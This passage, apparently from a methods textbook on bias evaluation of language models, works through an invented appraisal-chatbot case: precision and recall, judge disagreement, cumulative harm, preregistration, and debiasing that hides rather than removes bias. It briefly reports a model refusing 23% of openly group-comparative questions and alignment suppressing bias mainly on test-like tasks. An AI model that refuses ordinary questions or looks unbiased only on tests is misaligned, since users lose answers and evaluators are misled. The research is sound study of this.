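| | Judged harmful | Judged harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 872 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Against the judges' verdicts, the rule's precision (correct flags) and recall (harmful pairs found) are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{12}{100} = 12\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{12}{40} = 30\%.$$

A rule that flagged 100 pairs at random would have an expected precision of 4% and recall of 10%, so the sentiment rule is three times as good as chance. It still misses most of the harmful pairs, and seven of every eight flags are false alarms. The rule matches the judges' verdicts on 88.4% of the pairs, but a rule that never flagged anything would match them on 96%.

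The recall is also uncertain because there are only 40 harmful pairs, and its 95% interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The company could not have calculated recall if the judges had read only the flagged pairs. If reading all 1,000 pairs is too expensive, the judges can read the flagged pairs and a random sample of the rest, though the estimate will be less precise.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Suppose that in 17 of the 28 misses, the draft praises the woman for being kind and the man for bringing in clients. In another six, it leaves out one of her achievements. The classifier may have scored the tone of these 23 pairs correctly, but the rule missed them because the harm wasn't negative sentiment, so the concept is too narrow. In the remaining five, the woman's draft contains a sarcastic insult that the classifier scored as positive. Those are faults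 in the classifier, and a better one might catch them.

False alarms can be sorted the same way. If 60 of the 88 drafts are negative in tone because they mention a cancelled project or a difficult market, but don't belittle anyone, the concept is too broad. If the other 28 differ only in their pronouns, the classifier is responding to gender.

Changing the threshold would not solve the main problem. A more lenient rule might flag 400 pairs and catch 24 of the 40 harmful ones, which would raise recall to 60% but cut precision to 6%. If a harmful draft is more cheerful than the man's, as Gemma's summaries of women tended to be, no threshold for lower sentiment will catch it.

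### When the judges disagree

The figure of 40 harmful pairs depends on how the company combines its judges' opinions. Suppose five people read each pair, and a pair counts as harmful if at least three say it is. If two were enough, the total might rise to 110, of which the rule flags 20. Precision would then be 20% and recall 18%, even though the rule and the drafts were the same.

Le Jeune and colleagues counted a pairing as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. The pairing of living in the countryside with being retired qualified, though its average rating was only 2.9. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 and 5 would produce both figures. Neither the median nor the average shows that the raters had split into two groups.

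Clearer instructions won't remove every disagreement, because people's experiences differ. In the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging women's and men's ratings would have hidden that mainly women found the stereotyped mistakes harmful. If the women at the company object to a draft but the men see nothing wrong with it, the company should report the two groups' ratings separately and ask the women why.

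Le Jeune and colleagues chose raters from a single country because people from different cultures would have disagreed more. This gave them a consistent standard, but the panel was 90% white and may have missed stereotypes that would offend people elsewhere. Using models as judges would not have solved this problem. The models' ratings correlated at 0.62 with the panel's, and compared with the panel, the models slightly overrated the harm of associations about gender and underrated the harm of those about age, religion and income.

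### Harm that builds up

Judging one pair at a time can miss harm that comes from repetition. Wang and colleagues compare stereotyped mistakes to microaggressions, small slights that seem trivial individually but contribute to a larger harm. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated the answers for female names as simpler or less technical in 52–55% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. People agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about qualities like these, so the difference may not be real. If it is, no single user could detect it, but it would affect many women.

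Small disadvantages can also compound over a career. Suppose a man has a 50% chance of winning each of three successive promotions, and lukewarm appraisals reduce a woman's chance to 45%. The probability of winning all three is 12.5% for him and 9.1% for her. A 10% disadvantage at each stage becomes a 27% disadvantage by the third, even if no judge would call any single appraisal harmful.

To detect this kind of harm, people have to judge many outputs together. The raters in the *StereoTales* study read descriptions of patterns across thousands of stories, not the stories themselves. One pattern was that characters with low incomes had only a basic education more often than other characters did. The appraisal company could take 50 drafts written under female names and 50 written from the same notes under male names, mask the names and pronouns, and have its committee members read both groups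 and say which they would rather promote from.

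## Revise the concept or the measure when they disagree

The appraisal company's sentiment rule flagged only 12 of the 40 pairs of drafts that its judges considered harmful. The company could buy a better classifier or score something other than sentiment. The right choice depends on how the test failed.

### What to change after a failed test

| Result | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score changes when someone rewords the prompt or repeats the test | The instrument | The gap is −0.06 after "Write an appraisal" and +0.03 after "Draft an appraisal" |
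| The score is stable but misses harm that judges find | What the researcher scores, and the concept too if its definition leaves out the harm | The draft is cheerful about Claire but omits the client she won |
| The difference runs the other way | The description | The model recommends women for jobs more often than men |
| The score is stable, but a good test finds no harm | The claim, which should now cover only the difference itself | Stories about women are slightly gloomier, but readers don't mind and no decision depends on them |

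Stability comes first, because a noisy score can miss harm or point the wrong way by chance.

The second row allows two repairs. If the specification is about credit for good work, sentiment was the wrong thing to score, and the definition can stay. If the specification is about negative text, the definition has to change, and the company should say openly that it is now testing a different claim. Most of the rule's 28 misses need one of these repairs, and only the five misread insults need a better classifier.

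Hiring is an example of the third row. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that they favoured female candidates. The preference was weak before alignment (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and stronger after it. A researcher who expected the opposite should report this result as it stands. The preference might still reflect benevolent sexism, but that is a new hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

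Narrowing a claim because nobody found harm makes sense only if the test could have detected harm. A company with 200 female employees has too few records of its own to rule out lost promotions. The company also needs to retest a measure that works for appraisals before applying it to job adverts. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

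### Revising until the data fit

Each revision may be reasonable, but a researcher who can keep revising will eventually find bias in a fair model. Suppose a chatbot treats women and men identically, and a researcher tries ten independent scores, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%.$$

Overlap between real scores lowers the figure, but the freedom to vary the names, prompts and threshold raises it. Conversely, a developer who wants to report no bias can drop each measure that shows a gap.

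None of this requires dishonesty. *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) warns of a "garden of forking paths", in which researchers make decisions implicitly, guided by common sense and the data. It proposes preregistration, writing down the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data. This separates exploratory research, which produces hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests them.

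The company got the idea that the drafts gave women less credit from reading its 28 misses, so it can't use the same drafts to confirm that idea. Suppose a new rule based on credit catches 31 of the original 40 harmful pairs. The company then collects 1,000 new pairs, with different names and notes, and the judges find 38 of them harmful. The rule catches 21. Recall has fallen from 78% to 55%, probably in part because the company designed the rule around the earlier misses. The company should report 55%, which is still well above the sentiment rule's 30%.

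Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) doubt that preregistration solves the problem. Researchers can still form their hypotheses after they know the results, and a field that rewards registered plans may neglect exploration. The first objection is serious for bias tests, because anyone can quickly run one on a public model and then register the result as a prediction. Testing on data that don't exist yet is a better safeguard. The company could register its plan now and test it on next year's notes.

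*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes that researchers who build predictive models register their plans in two stages. They first specify the problem, data, metrics and baselines, then complete a second step after training but before they look at the test data. The company could adapt this by first specifying the harm, the desired outcome and the judges. It could then use half its drafts to choose a score, and register that score, its threshold and the result that would refute the claim before it looks at the other half.

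Before any revision, it helps researchers to ask whether they would make the same change if the gap had the opposite sign. For example, a measure that misreads insults is faulty whichever direction the gap runs. Researchers should also report the versions they abandoned, with their results.

### Word embeddings that passed their own test

Developers can make the opposite mistake and keep changing the model until the score looks good, without asking whether the score still means anything. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) described the classic case in *Lipstick on a Pig*.

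In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues had defined the gender bias of a word $w$ in a word embedding as

$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w}\cdot(\overrightarrow{he} - \overrightarrow{she}),$$

where every vector has length 1. A positive value means that the word leans towards "he". They removed the bias by setting this component to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, as "mother" is. They also made the neutral words equally close to both members of dozens of pairs such as "he" and "she". In 2018, Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in the last number of each vector, which users could then discard. Both methods greatly reduced bias as defined, and the embeddings still did well on standard tests of word similarity.

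An invented example shows what the definition missed. Suppose each word's vector has three numbers, and the first one records gender. "Nurse" is (−0.5, 0.8, 0.1), "receptionist" is (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2) and "captain" is (0.5, 0.1, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero gives all three words a bias of zero. But "nurse" still has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "receptionist" and only 0.25 with "captain", so the two stereotypically female jobs remain close together.

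Gonen and Goldberg checked whether this happened in the real embeddings. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and clustered them into two groups by similarity. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested whether it could predict which way another 4,000 had leaned. They then counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had leaned male, and correlated that count with the word's original bias.

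| Test | Bolukbasi's method, before | After | Zhao's method, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original lean | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with male neighbours, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with male neighbours, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows. For Zhao's method, "before" means ordinary embeddings trained on the same text. Female names also remained closer to family words, and male names to career words.

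The clustering result probably overstates the hidden bias. The words that leaned most female included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that leaned most male included "rookie" and "training camp". An embedding with no gender information would still separate clothing from sport. The professions are better evidence because they all concern work.

The study didn't measure harm either, but it explains how harm could occur. A program that screens CVs could learn to favour words that are more common in men's CVs, even if it isn't given anyone's gender. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it. Removing that direction therefore left most of the bias in place, where the measure could no longer detect it.

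### The same problem in language models

Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, took three models that respond to spoken questions and trained them to give a chosen kind of answer on a multiple-choice test of gender bias. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but the behaviour carried over only partly to a second test. After LLaMA-Omni had learned to give the neutral answer, it answered "none of the above" more than 70% of the time on the second test, although that wasn't an option. In longer tasks, such as career advice and stories, the effects were small and inconsistent. Each long task used only 20 voices, so the study could have missed modest improvements.

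Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern counterpart to the embedding study in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*. They trained three open models on more than 12,000 examples from five bias datasets. Before and after training, each model continued sentences such as "My friend is an electrician" 60 times per occupation. The bias score was the share of continuations about a woman minus the share about a man. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17, and the model's general abilities hardly changed.

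The researchers then tried two more realistic tasks. In reading exercises for people learning English, a measure of gender differences between occupations fell from 0.28 to 0.08. In bedtime stories, the training didn't reduce bias. The model's internal representations still linked occupations with gender, and some prompts could bring the bias back.

When Bouchouchi and colleagues erased the gender direction during the model's calculations, its output became less biased, even in stories. They measured something different from Gonen and Goldberg, though the two results seem to contradict each other. Bouchouchi and colleagues counted explicit signs of gender, such as "he" and "she", which the gender direction should affect most. Their result doesn't show whether the stories still described nurses as gentle and electricians as bold.

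A sentiment gap may be especially easy to close. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attempts to train models to produce a chosen mix of genders and sentiments in stories about people at work. The method it proposes was the best at steering sentiment, but no method reliably controlled gender. A developer might therefore close a sentiment gap while the model still assigns the same jobs to the same genders.

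Safety training can also have opposite effects on two measures of the same bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) measured racial bias in Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Explicit bias fell from 50% to 8%. But in a word-association task, where 50% would be unbiased, the rate at which the model paired "black" with negative words rose from 64% to 91%. When the prompts instead used names typical of each race, the aligned model's rate was 38.5%, below the unbiased level, so the direction of the bias depended on how the prompt signalled race.

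Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, argue more generally that alignment teaches models to suppress stereotypes on tasks that look like bias tests, but their most striking figures fit this claim poorly. GPT-5.4 mini refused 23% of questions that openly asked it to choose between groups, but it chose the stereotypical option every time it answered. When it completed sentences, a less obvious test, it refused under 2% and was stereotypical only 57% of the time. The figures do show that a score can depend heavily on the task and on how refusals are treated.

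In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four mitigation methods to ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias frequently increased others or made the text less coherent. Anyone who trains a model to reduce a gap between female and male names should therefore hold out at least one test in a different format from those used in training, and also measure racial bias and text quality.

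### Results that someone can act on

Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, call a bias measure actionable to the degree that its results enable informed action. They reviewed 146 papers that proposed bias measures. They couldn't tell what concept of bias the measure was for in 25% of the papers, and 47% mentioned no intended use. Most papers (77%) gave an ideal score, but only about a third of those discussed it. The review gives two counts of the papers that dealt with reliability, 28 in its text and 59 in its table, both a minority.

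One of their examples is a program that Amazon began developing in 2014 to screen CVs. It ranked women lower. Amazon found that CVs did worse if they included the word "women's" or lacked words that male engineers tended to use, such as "executed". It first edited the program to ignore these terms, but, as with the debiased embeddings, other words can carry the same information. It later stopped using the program to rank candidates. Because Amazon hadn't published the results, applicants couldn't decide to withdraw and regulators couldn't intervene.

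To act on a result, people need to know the measure's purpose, the concept it measures, where it applies, its possible range, its ideal value and its reliability. Delobelle and colleagues add that researchers should connect particular scores to particular harms. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate language models professionally and heard that this connection is often missing. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Half of the interviewees were uneasy about public benchmarks because a model may have been trained on the questions.

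Some interviewees also gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. That is understandable in a busy team, but a harm without a fix can still be a good reason not to use a product.

### The claim, revised

The original claim was that language models attach negative sentiment to female names. A better measure cannot make this true of language models in general, because the direction of the effect differs between models and tasks. The appraisal company can replace it with the following claim, which uses invented figures.

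| Part | Revised specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | Given the same notes, the chatbot credits employees with female names with fewer of their achievements than employees with male names, by at least 5 percentage points |
| Measure | The share of achievements in the notes that the draft presents as the employee's own work: the mean for female names minus the mean for male names |
| Desired outcome | No gap, and nearly every achievement credited to everyone |
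| Harm | The promotion committee underrates women because it doesn't see what they did |
| Limits | One version of one chatbot, English appraisals at one company, and names that readers there take to be female or male; insults need a separate count |
| Refuted if | The 95% interval for the gap lies entirely above −5 points |

If a typical set of notes lists ten achievements, a gap of 5 points means one fewer achievement for every two appraisals. The company should agree on this threshold with the committee beforehand.

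A gap of −2 points with an interval from −4 to 0 would refute the claim, although women might still get slightly less credit. A gap of −9 with an interval from −12 to −6 would support it. With a gap of −6 and an interval from −10 to −2, the company would need more data.

### What to report

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues end their review with questions that every report of a bias test should answer, including why the researchers chose those models and how the desired outcome connects to the harm. For a test of names, a report should give:

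- the harm, who suffers it, and how the model's output could lead to it
- the desired outcome, and the score that a model with that behaviour would get
- the model versions and dates, and any sign that a model trained on the test
- every name and prompt, with the reason for choosing it and the country where the names signal gender
- the classifier or judges, and their error rates for texts about women and about men
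- the gap with its sign and interval, next to the smallest gap that matters
- how far the gap moved with different wording, names and scores
- the evidence that connects the score to behaviour in use and to harm, or a plain statement that there is none
- what the researchers fixed before they saw the data, what they changed afterwards, and which results come from fresh data
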